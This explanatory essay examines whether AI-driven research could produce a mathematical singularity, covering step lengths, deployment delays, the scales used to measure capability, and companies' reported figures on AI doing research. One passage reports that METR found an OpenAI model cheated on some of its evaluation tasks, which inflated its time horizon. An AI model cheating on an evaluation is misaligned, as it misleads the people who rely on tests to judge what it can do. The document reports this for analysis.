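The steps in AI research are much longer. A company has to design a change, test it, train a model and deploy it before the improvement can help with the next one. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It varies widely. An AI system might take seconds to rewrite the surrounding program that gives it instructions and tools. A better method for the main training run takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

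In a model with steps, the gain on each trip around the loop depends on the level at the start of that trip. Take the explosive formula *f*(*A*) = *A*², start at 1, and let each trip take a year. The new level is then the old level plus its square:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million, 11 trillion

That is six years of growth. The continuous version of the same equation, with the same starting level and constant, reaches infinity after exactly one year. The version with steps has only reached 2 by then, and it stays finite on every later date.

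If the generation time is fixed, no singularity is possible however large the gains are, because only finitely many trips around the loop fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum, because such a loop can't make more trips than one that always runs at the minimum.

Doubling time obscures this because it depends on both the length of a loop and the gain it brings. Ord points out that doubling something every second and quadrupling it every two seconds give the same doubling time. In the example above, the average doubling takes 67 days in the fourth year, 34 in the fifth and 17 in the sixth, although every loop still takes a year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero shows only that growth is super-exponential.

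### Two conditions

What if the generation time does keep shrinking? Ord proves that a loop with separate steps has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- the lengths of the steps add up to a finite total (the *Zeno condition*);
- the gains from the steps add up to infinity (the *boundlessness condition*).

The Zeno condition requires the stages of the feedback loop to get shorter fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is also the usual reply to Zeno of Elea, who argued that a runner can never finish a course because he must first cover half of it, then half of the rest, and so on. The other condition is needed because infinitely many improvements can still add up to a finite amount, as in Walsh's example of a machine whose improvements halve each time.

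The proof is that if both conditions hold, infinitely many steps happen before a certain date, and their combined gains raise *A* past every finite level. If either condition fails, then only finitely many steps have happened by any given date, or *A* never exceeds some ceiling.

Whether the steps shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time can depend on a small difference in their lengths. Suppose the first step takes a year. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the *n*th 1/*n* of a year, the total time grows without limit. If the *n*th step takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year instead, infinitely many steps take about 100.6 years in total. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, since a million steps take 14.4 years in the first and 13.5 in the second.

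The conditions are also independent, so extra growth can't make up for steps that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two extreme loops. In the first, the *n*th step takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Starting from 1, *A* becomes 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits, yet the loop has no singularity. In the second, the *n*th step takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, but the loop reaches a singularity after about a century. One day before it, *A* has risen by about 1,050.

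The first loop is a far greater concern for anyone worried about the speed of AI progress. Whether growth becomes a singularity in the mathematical sense depends almost entirely on whether the steps shrink towards zero, and very little on how much happens in each step.

Growth that happens in separate steps can still produce a singularity. In the main model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, and a singularity is certain whenever *r* is above 1. The average wait for the next improvement shrinks by a constant factor each time, so the waits add up to a finite total. Randomness affects only when the singularity happens. If each improvement doubles software quality, and the other values are those of Chan and colleagues, the singularity falls between 9.7 and 31.9 months after the start in 90% of cases.

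### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The idea of research that speeds up its own tools goes back at least to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He considered a scientific community of people and machines working on better computers. Sponsors spend a fixed sum each year on machines that can do the work of computer scientists. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size, and every two years if machines double its size.

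Solomonoff supposed that the spending would start when 10,000 machines, each equal to one person, cost 100 million dollars, which he expected around 2025. His equations reach infinity after 11.11 years if spending is 10 million dollars a year, and after 4.62 years if it is 100 million. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought the scientific community could well grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

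Ord gives a simpler version in steps. In it, AI systems do all the work of doubling computer speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Each step doubles the speed and the steps add up to a finite time, so the model meets both conditions and has a singularity at the end of year four.

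Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, however fast the researchers are. The first five doublings are unaffected. The sixth would have taken three weeks, but it and every later doubling now take a month. The table also shows what happens if the minimum is a year.

| Years elapsed | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
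| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | no finite value | 64 | 8 |
| 5 | no value | 262,144 | 16 |
| 6 | no value | 1.07 billion | 32 |

If each doubling takes at least one month, computers are 64 times as fast at year four, and their speed then grows about 4,000-fold every year. That growth is enormous, but it is no longer a singularity. If each doubling takes at least one year, there is no singularity either, and speed ends up doubling every year, which is fast but not much like an explosion. The two cases are mathematically alike, but the minimum doubling time makes a great difference to people living through them.

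Chips get harder to improve, but on its own this only delays the singularity in the model. If each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the last, as with chip density, and twice as much labour did the work twice as fast, each step would take 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%. The singularity would then come after about four years and eight months instead of four years. If steps could not get shorter than some minimum length, there would be no singularity.

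A singularity doesn't even require computers to get exponentially faster. Ord describes how Moravec worked out the slowest improvement that would suffice if each new generation of computers took the same amount of work to design. If the tenth generation is 10 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 100 times as fast, the time needed to design each generation shrinks like 1/*n* and there is no singularity. If the tenth is 100 times as fast and the hundredth 10,000 times, the time shrinks like 1/*n*² and there is one. Moravec's exact threshold is just above the first case. The *n*th generation has to be more than *n* × log *n* × log log *n* (and so on) times as fast as the first. The same threshold separates finite from infinite totals in the blow-up condition.

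A singularity isn't necessarily likely just because it requires such modest improvement. The models of Solomonoff and Moravec assume that the whole process speeds up with the researchers. But a chip generation with a new manufacturing method needs a new factory, and designing chips faster doesn't get the factory built faster. For software, Forethought has considered AI systems that keep shortening the time needed to train their successors. That could work for a while, but neither Forethought nor Ord expects the training time to approach zero.

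Ord anticipates the objection that some loops are already very short. He argues that an AI system that redesigns the program around it every few seconds improves only a small part of what makes it good at research. It soon runs out of useful changes unless something also improves the underlying model, which takes longer. This seems right, though it is a judgement about AI research. Every computation takes some time, whatever the technology, so no physical loop can have a generation time of zero. One month is a guess at the minimum, but it is very safe to assume that the minimum is above zero.

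### A delay between an idea and its use

Li and colleagues reach a similar result without dividing progress into steps. They keep the growth equation, but assume that an improvement enlarges the AI workforce only after a deployment time *D*. Research labour therefore depends on what software was like some time ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on what software is like now:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*(*t*)^(1 − β) × (*k* × *A*(*t* − *D*))^λ

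Here *c* and *k* are constants, and *A*(*t* − *D*) is the level of software a time *D* earlier. Any fixed delay provably prevents a singularity in this model, whatever the value of *r*.

To see why, suppose the delay is three months. The software that will run the AI workforce over the next three months already exists, so the amount of labour on each day is settled and finite. Because labour is finite and ideas get harder to find, *A* can only rise by a finite amount in that time. The same argument then applies to every later three-month period. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay also prevents a singularity in a version of the model where improvements arrive one at a time at random moments.

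Growth is still super-exponential if *r* is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* grows by a factor of *r* in every period of length *D*. With a three-month delay and *r* at 1.386, this logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so software would go from a million times better than at the start to about a trillion times better in that time.

Like the minimum of one month, a delay removes the infinity but leaves the growth enormous. It also weakens the claim that people care about. Suppose progress had reached ten times its starting speed, with software doubling about every two weeks. In the three months before an improvement came into use, software would improve roughly 50-fold. The workforce would always be running on software 50 times worse than the best available, while facing problems as hard as the best software makes them. A rough calculation with the values of Chan and colleagues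 suggests that software would have to improve something like 100-million-fold before progress became ten times faster, compared with 370-fold without the delay. If software could improve only a million-fold, the tenfold acceleration would not happen.

A company in that position would have good reason to shorten the delay, and perhaps it could. The delay in the model is fixed, but Ord notes that a singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough. Li and colleagues add that their proof doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback channel alongside the delayed one. This gap in the theorem is small in practice, because no channel is truly instantaneous. If every channel had some minimum delay, the argument about successive periods would still work.

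### The phases of an explosion

If the generation time has a minimum, acceleration has to come from somewhere else once the loop reaches it, or stop. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more and more of the work and shorten the loop. The growth rate climbs, so progress is super-exponential.
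3. The loop is as short as it can get. Progress is exponential again, at a machine pace.
4. *A* approaches a ceiling, and progress slows down and levels off.

The example with a minimum of one month fits this sequence quite well. Growth accelerates for nearly four years, and then speed doubles every month. If computers could never become more than a million times as fast as at the start, this machine-paced exponential phase would last only about fourteen months. If the limit were 50 times, computers would reach it before the phase began.

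A ceiling can slow growth gradually. In the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 99% as fast as it would be without one, and at 50% it is half as fast. Ord lists several possible ceilings, from the limits of intelligence itself to the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. He warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached the highest of them. Some weakness in the system that began the process could leave an AI system stuck far below what is physically possible.

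His phases are plausible, but the third is exponential only if every trip around the loop improves *A* by the same percentage. If a growing AI workforce makes the percentage rise, growth continues to accelerate, as in the sequence that went from 1 to 11 trillion in six trips. If ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, the percentage falls and progress slows well before any ceiling. A minimum generation time rules out a singularity in all three cases, but it doesn't determine which of them would happen.

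The sequence distinguishes a limit on how fast AI can improve from a limit on how good it can become, which people often confuse. The first could end the acceleration while AI was still far from the second. Someone who argues that intelligence has no known ceiling has therefore not shown that progress will keep accelerating.

### What a diverging model is good for

Equations that have a singularity can be useful even if no real loop can satisfy the conditions for one. Exponential growth can't continue indefinitely either. If nothing stopped the growth, the descendants of a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Biologists still use the exponential formula because it describes the first several hours well.

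A hyperbola can be useful in the same way, and it can describe a large increase before it fails. The one in the first section's table starts at 100 and becomes infinite at the end of year five. If some limit takes effect one month before that, the formula will have been right for more than 98% of the five years and will have correctly given a rise from 100 to 6,000. A forecast that assumed steady 25% growth, the first year's rate, would have given about 300. Ord observes that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description earlier than exponential growth would, but not necessarily at a lower level.

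Some economists have tried to exclude such models on principle. Sandberg discusses a paper that calls an account of the growth of knowledge plausible only if knowledge is finite at every future date and did not start from nothing at some date in the past. If growth is proportional to a power of existing knowledge, only an exponent of exactly 1 meets both conditions, because a higher exponent makes knowledge infinite at some future date and a lower one makes it zero at some past date. A preference about endpoints is weak support for such a specific conclusion about research. Sandberg also objects that a simple model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. A model with a singularity may fit present growth well and fail later, when some neglected factor becomes important.

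Kendiukhov and Sandberg both quote the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard every singularity in a model as an idealisation that signals "an important transition or change of regime". On this view, the date of the singularity is still informative, because something has to change before then. The change may come much earlier. World population growth, for example, changed regime in the 1960s, about sixty years before the singularity in von Foerster's formula.

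A hyperbola can be useful for describing growth only over the range before its singularity. Over a limited range, a curve that never becomes infinite could fit nearly as well, just as an ordinary exponential stays close to the curve with an exponent of 1.01 for the first 20,000-fold of growth. So if a hyperbola fits the data clearly better than an exponential, that supports the claim that AI is raising the growth rate, but it can't support the claim that growth will become infinite.

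The practical importance of the feedback loop also does not depend on the shape of the curve. Ord ends with a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. If progress was exponential before, it is exponential afterwards, with no further acceleration and no singularity of any kind, but each year would still bring ten years of human-paced progress.

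## What quantity is supposed to accelerate

The growth equations describe software efficiency, which has a usable unit, so they don't require a definition of intelligence. But people who expect an intelligence explosion mostly care about what AI systems will be able to do, and ability has no obvious unit. Critics object that "AI progress is speeding up" means nothing until someone chooses a scale, because the same history could be a slowdown on another scale.

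It may be impossible to rank AI systems from less to more intelligent. Even if everyone agreed on a ranking, it might not show how far apart the systems are, so we couldn't use it to judge whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the problem with temperature. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as going from 2°C to 3°C, so the Celsius scale has meaningful distances. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. A percentage growth rate needs both meaningful distances and a true zero.

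### Putting AI systems in order

Thorstad points out that a claim about a singularity has to name the quantity that will grow. He discusses general intelligence, and notes that several writers doubt whether the concept is clear enough to use. He grants it for the sake of argument, but when somebody claims that AI became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, he wants to know which notion of intelligence could make that true. The figure equals 25 doublings, one every two years, which is Moore's law. It is reasonable as a claim about chips, but it is hard to say what it would mean for intelligence.

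Chollet's definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which Thorstad and Ord both cite, changes how systems rank. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Suppose one program masters a board game after ten million practice games, and another gets nearly as good after a thousand. The second program is less capable but much more intelligent in Chollet's sense. AI companies could therefore make their systems steadily more capable by giving them more practice, without making them any more intelligent. The feedback loop depends on how good a system is at AI research, however it acquired that ability, though a slow learner would presumably struggle in a field whose problems keep changing.

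Ability alone doesn't rank AI models perfectly either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a single capability score based on its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

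Still, ranking models in a single order works better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the one-number method accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many benchmarks, ranks 74 models by a similar method. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with the one from Epoch AI, a research institute whose index uses the method of Ho and colleagues. High correlations are easier to get when a list runs from weak old models to strong new ones, so they don't show which of two similar models is better. But a rough order seems good enough for comparing models released years apart.

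### Chess ratings

Measuring how far apart two abilities are is harder than ranking them, even in chess, where hardly anyone disputes the ranking. Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict who will win. These ratings are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength such that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. Someone with ten times your strength beats you ten times for every game you win. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an older rating system. By convention, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength.

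Imagine a program that starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 400 points every five years. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 15 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear when measured in rating points, exponential when measured in odds, and has almost stopped when measured by share of games won.

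Ord complains that papers report linear progress in chess programs when they could equally well report exponential progress. The same complaint applies to the contrast between exponential progress in hardware and linear progress in chess, which seemed to favour Chollet's theory of scientific progress. This doesn't prove Chollet wrong, because the odds of winning are no truer a measure of chess ability than the ratings.

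Chess is also an unusually easy case, because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning at it. Even there, Lewis finds the odds misleading. The best programs would never lose to a person however many games they played, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They owe much of their record to never making a clear mistake. They draw with one another so reliably that tournament organisers start them from lopsided positions to find out which is stronger. Outside games, the odds are an even poorer measure of ability. If one AI system outscored another on a coding test 99.9% of the time, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1, but it wouldn't necessarily be a thousand times better at writing software.

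### A straight line and an exponential

The two best-known measures of general AI progress seem to show different patterns of growth. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by 14 to 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially over much of the same period, doubling every few months.

Epoch's index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

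score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce the known results. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because different benchmarks were tested on overlapping sets of models, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both.

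The index's units are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, explains that Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year. A year of progress beyond GPT-5 is a gain of 21% on their scale but about 10% on Epoch's. Neither scale has a true zero, so these percentages are meaningless, and it makes no sense to ask whether capability on this index is growing by a constant percentage.

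METR's measure is expressed in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how it is calculated. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. It times several engineers on each task, typically about four, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it couldn't get a valid time this way and used an expert's figure. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually several times. METR fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-4, it is about 4 minutes.

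Ho and colleagues report that, according to METR's researchers, the doubling time may have shortened in 2024 from about seven months to four. METR's graph ends with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, in May 2026.

The disagreement between the line and the exponential turns out to be mostly one of units. When Ho and colleagues compared the two measures, they found that capability was close to a linear function of the logarithm of the time horizon:

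time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The fit is good but imperfect, with an R² of 0.85. According to the formula, the time horizon doubles whenever capability rises by 0.19, or about five points on Epoch's published index. (This conversion is rough, partly because two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have different scores.) At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon doubles roughly every four months, much as METR found. Lewis says the two graphs are essentially the same, with one axis transformed.

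Both measures also sped up in 2024. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the annual gain nearly doubled around April of that year. Lewis warns that the two measures may agree because they share a fault, since people design and choose tests to separate the AI models available at the time.

### Unequal steps

The logistic curve determines the distances on Epoch's index, so the straight line does not show that progress is really linear and the exponential an illusion. By assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark equals a rise from 50% to 73%. Lewis compares this to classical IQ tests, whose designers rank people by score and then stretch the ranks to fit a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the designers stipulated it.

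Other S-shaped curves would fit the benchmark data about as well and give somewhat different distances. Lewis thinks this hardly affects the overall picture and worries more about the benchmarks. If each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on the new benchmarks could keep rising as fast as ever even while AI progress slows. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress only if the curve has the same shape on every benchmark, which is doubtful.

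Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. A system can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one. The relationship may be different again for tasks that take people weeks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

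Their statistical model also gives each AI system an ability score that isn't converted into time. Once rescaled, these scores match METR's published time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the same model's corrected time horizons do. So METR's figures may partly be ability scores expressed in minutes.

Measuring progress in minutes still seems reasonable for some purposes. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that is generally critical of benchmark graphs, counts time horizons among the more "natural" measures because they estimate a real-world quantity. A manager who wants to know how long a job she can hand over to an AI system needs an answer in hours, so for her the exponential curve is the relevant one. But a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to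 the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. The same would be true of any model that more than doubled the previous record.

Even the number of hours can depend on a judgement about scoring. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated in some of its attempts. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Ord notes that METR says its current tasks can't measure horizons longer than 16 hours, and the two higher figures are well beyond that.

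### A harmless infinity

A measure of ability can even reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. If we count tasks instead of hours, a system that succeeds 90% of the time fails once in 10 tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in 100 tasks, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the number of tasks per failure is infinite. Most systems never become perfectly reliable, but one could do so without any paradox, at least on a limited set of tasks.

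Suppose the success rate rises by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Success rate | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | no finite value |

The right-hand column is the hyperbola from the first section's table, divided by ten. It has a finite-time singularity at the end of year five. The success rate rises in a straight line to its maximum of 100%.

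Physicists call this a *coordinate singularity*, one that comes from the system of measurement and disappears in a better system. Longitude has one at the North Pole. A traveller's longitude jumps by 180 degrees as she walks straight across the pole, although nothing physical changes there. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates. The singularity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates. Ord calls that kind *essential*, but the word has a different meaning in complex analysis, which Ulam and von Neumann may have had in mind.

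METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. Ord says that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, however long they were. The definition requires even less, because the horizon is the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, and a system that succeeded 60% of the time at every length would never reach that point. A system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or be unable to learn on the job, and other systems might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. An infinite horizon also wouldn't imply that the feedback loop was running any faster, because the horizon measures how long tasks are, not how quickly the system does them.

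### What survives a change of scale

Ord partly answers the scale problem. Taking the logarithm of a measure can change whether its growth counts as super-exponential, but not whether the measure diverges.

Ord's system, which improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and so on, grows super-exponentially, but the logarithm of its level rises roughly with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. By contrast, the hyperbola 1/(1 − *t*) reaches 10 when *t* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Its base-10 logarithm is only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also passes every finite level before *t* reaches 1. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so if either meets the blow-up condition, the other does too.

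Most of the serious debate is about whether AI keeps the growth rate constant or raises it, and the answer can depend on the scale used. Of the four claims, the one least affected by a change of scale is that growth will reach infinity at a definite date, but hardly anyone believes it.

Ord's answer covers only changes of scale that keep an unlimited quantity unlimited, such as taking logarithms. Converting tasks per failure into a success rate isn't one of them. His answer also doesn't help when a measure captures only part of what people mean by ability. Software efficiency is an important example because it is the quantity in most of the growth equations. If it became infinite, a company would in effect have unlimited computing power, but Ord doubts that this would make its AI systems good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a program can check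 the answer, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Software efficiency could then become infinite while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

Even if growth stays finite, it is unclear how much a given gain in efficiency would improve ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. According to the paper, this could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

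Ho and colleagues find that capability, as measured on their scale, rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, which gives one way to convert efficiency into ability. By Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenfold acceleration requires software to become 370 times as efficient. If that means training efficiency, it would add about one unit of capability with the hardware held fixed, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and lengthen time horizons about 40-fold. These figures are very uncertain because the estimate of what computing power contributes comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, time horizons could lengthen by anywhere from about 14-fold to 80-fold. Still, "370 times better software" and "another step like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5" may describe the same improvement, though they give very different impressions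 of its size.

Comparing dates avoids much of this difficulty, because it requires an agreed ranking of AI systems but no unit of intelligence. Suppose AI-driven research begins in January 2027 and by January 2028 reaches a level that people working alone would have reached in January 2037. That is ten years of progress in one, whether measured in rating points, odds, hours or any other scale that ranks the systems in the same order. Chan and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they define an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months.

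To estimate how far people would have got without AI's help, forecasters have to extend a past trend, and the result depends on the scale they choose. A straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's graph give roughly the same forecast, because Epoch's index is close to the logarithm of METR's measure. A straight line through METR's figures in hours would give a much lower forecast, and progress at the usual pace would look like an explosion by comparison.

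## What has been measured so far and whether acceleration could be recognised

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do, and these figures have risen steeply. They don't measure AI's effect on the pace of AI progress, although people cite them as evidence that progress is speeding up.

### AI's share of the work

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. These two figures are nearly the same fact, because if engineers still wrote as much code by hand as before and Claude wrote the rest, an eightfold increase would put Claude's share at seven eighths, or 87.5%.

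Anthropic also has a measure that covers both research and code. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings, so its models both did the work and assessed it.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Li and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, its coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) were running for 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a person worked by mid-August.

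The running-time figure can't show whether AI's share of research labour has reached the 72% that, on Chan and colleagues' values, it would need for progress to speed up with a constant human staff. The figure gives a share of 76% (3.1 out of 4.1), but the share in the growth equation depends on how much research the extra AI labour produces, which running time doesn't measure. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much running time as one that makes a discovery. Li and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a measure of research labour, and add that OpenAI's own report mentions two complications: the company's computing power was growing too, and the agents still depended on people to steer them.

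All these numbers come from the companies themselves. Fortune points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while urging the whole industry to pause, and impressive figures would help with either. The figures may still be accurate, but tests by outsiders are stronger evidence.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviews outside studies with mixed results. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, found that AI-generated research ideas rate highly compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, found weaknesses in how LLMs judge which ideas are worth pursuing and in how they carry them out. In the companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where a program can score each attempt, but they seldom succeed at complex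 debugging.

AI models' judgement appears to be improving. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. If choosing well is the scarce skill in a laboratory, this improvement could matter more than the eightfold increase in code.

### The pace of progress

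Evidence about the pace of progress is scarcer and less dramatic. In the September 2026 system card (the report a company publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Anthropic can see its own records, and in the same month it reported a steep rise in Claude's share of the work. But its finding doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration. If AI had shortened the doubling time of software efficiency from 4.5 months to three, progress would be 50% faster and Anthropic could still report the same finding.

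Outsiders can look for an acceleration in the Epoch index, but it has risen at a steady 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Meanwhile, the amount of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff at the leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year. If the number of engineers at Anthropic kept growing at that rate, the company's total code output grew more than thirtyfold in about two years. If research effort had grown as much, progress should have become visibly faster. It didn't, so lines of code are probably a poor measure of research effort.

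But steady progress doesn't rule out an effect from AI. In the first section's invented example, AI cut the next doubling from fifteen months to the usual twelve, so a graph would show a constant rate and no sign of AI's contribution. The real companies were adding people and hardware as well as using AI, and any of these could have offset the growing difficulty of research. The index also lags because it registers an improvement only once outsiders can test a model that includes it. Any work Claude led in August 2026 will mostly show up in later models.

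The record so far is compatible with AI merely contributing to its own development and with AI keeping the growth rate constant. It is evidence against a large increase in the growth rate before autumn 2026, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Another approach is to measure the links in the feedback loop and work out whether they are strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues do this for what they call a *self-sustaining* acceleration, one that needs no growth in staff, hardware or other outside inputs. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, a narrower meaning than the one used here.)

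One analysis splits the loop into three links: from software to capability, from capability to research effort, and from research effort back to software. Each link's response is how much a given increase in the first quantity raises the second. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three responses exceeds 1.

The link from software to capability is the best measured. On Epoch's index, models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute rises by a factor of 2.7. If better software has the same effect as more training compute, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

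The returns to research effort, *r*, describe how much software efficiency improves as research effort grows. Effort includes people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. At that value, keeping software efficiency growing at the same rate requires effort to double each time efficiency doubles.

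There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining link, from capability to research effort, but the other two links determine how strong it has to be. If doubling software adds 4.5 points and must also double research effort, each point must raise effort by about 15% (as a logarithmic rate; compounded point by point, it is nearer 17%). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

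The paper then roughly estimates the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, and one influential study found that it made engineers less productive. In a spring 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. An increase from no benefit to fourfold productivity over 16 points works out at 9% a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by 47%, less than the 100% needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

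Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research, since experiments still need hardware.

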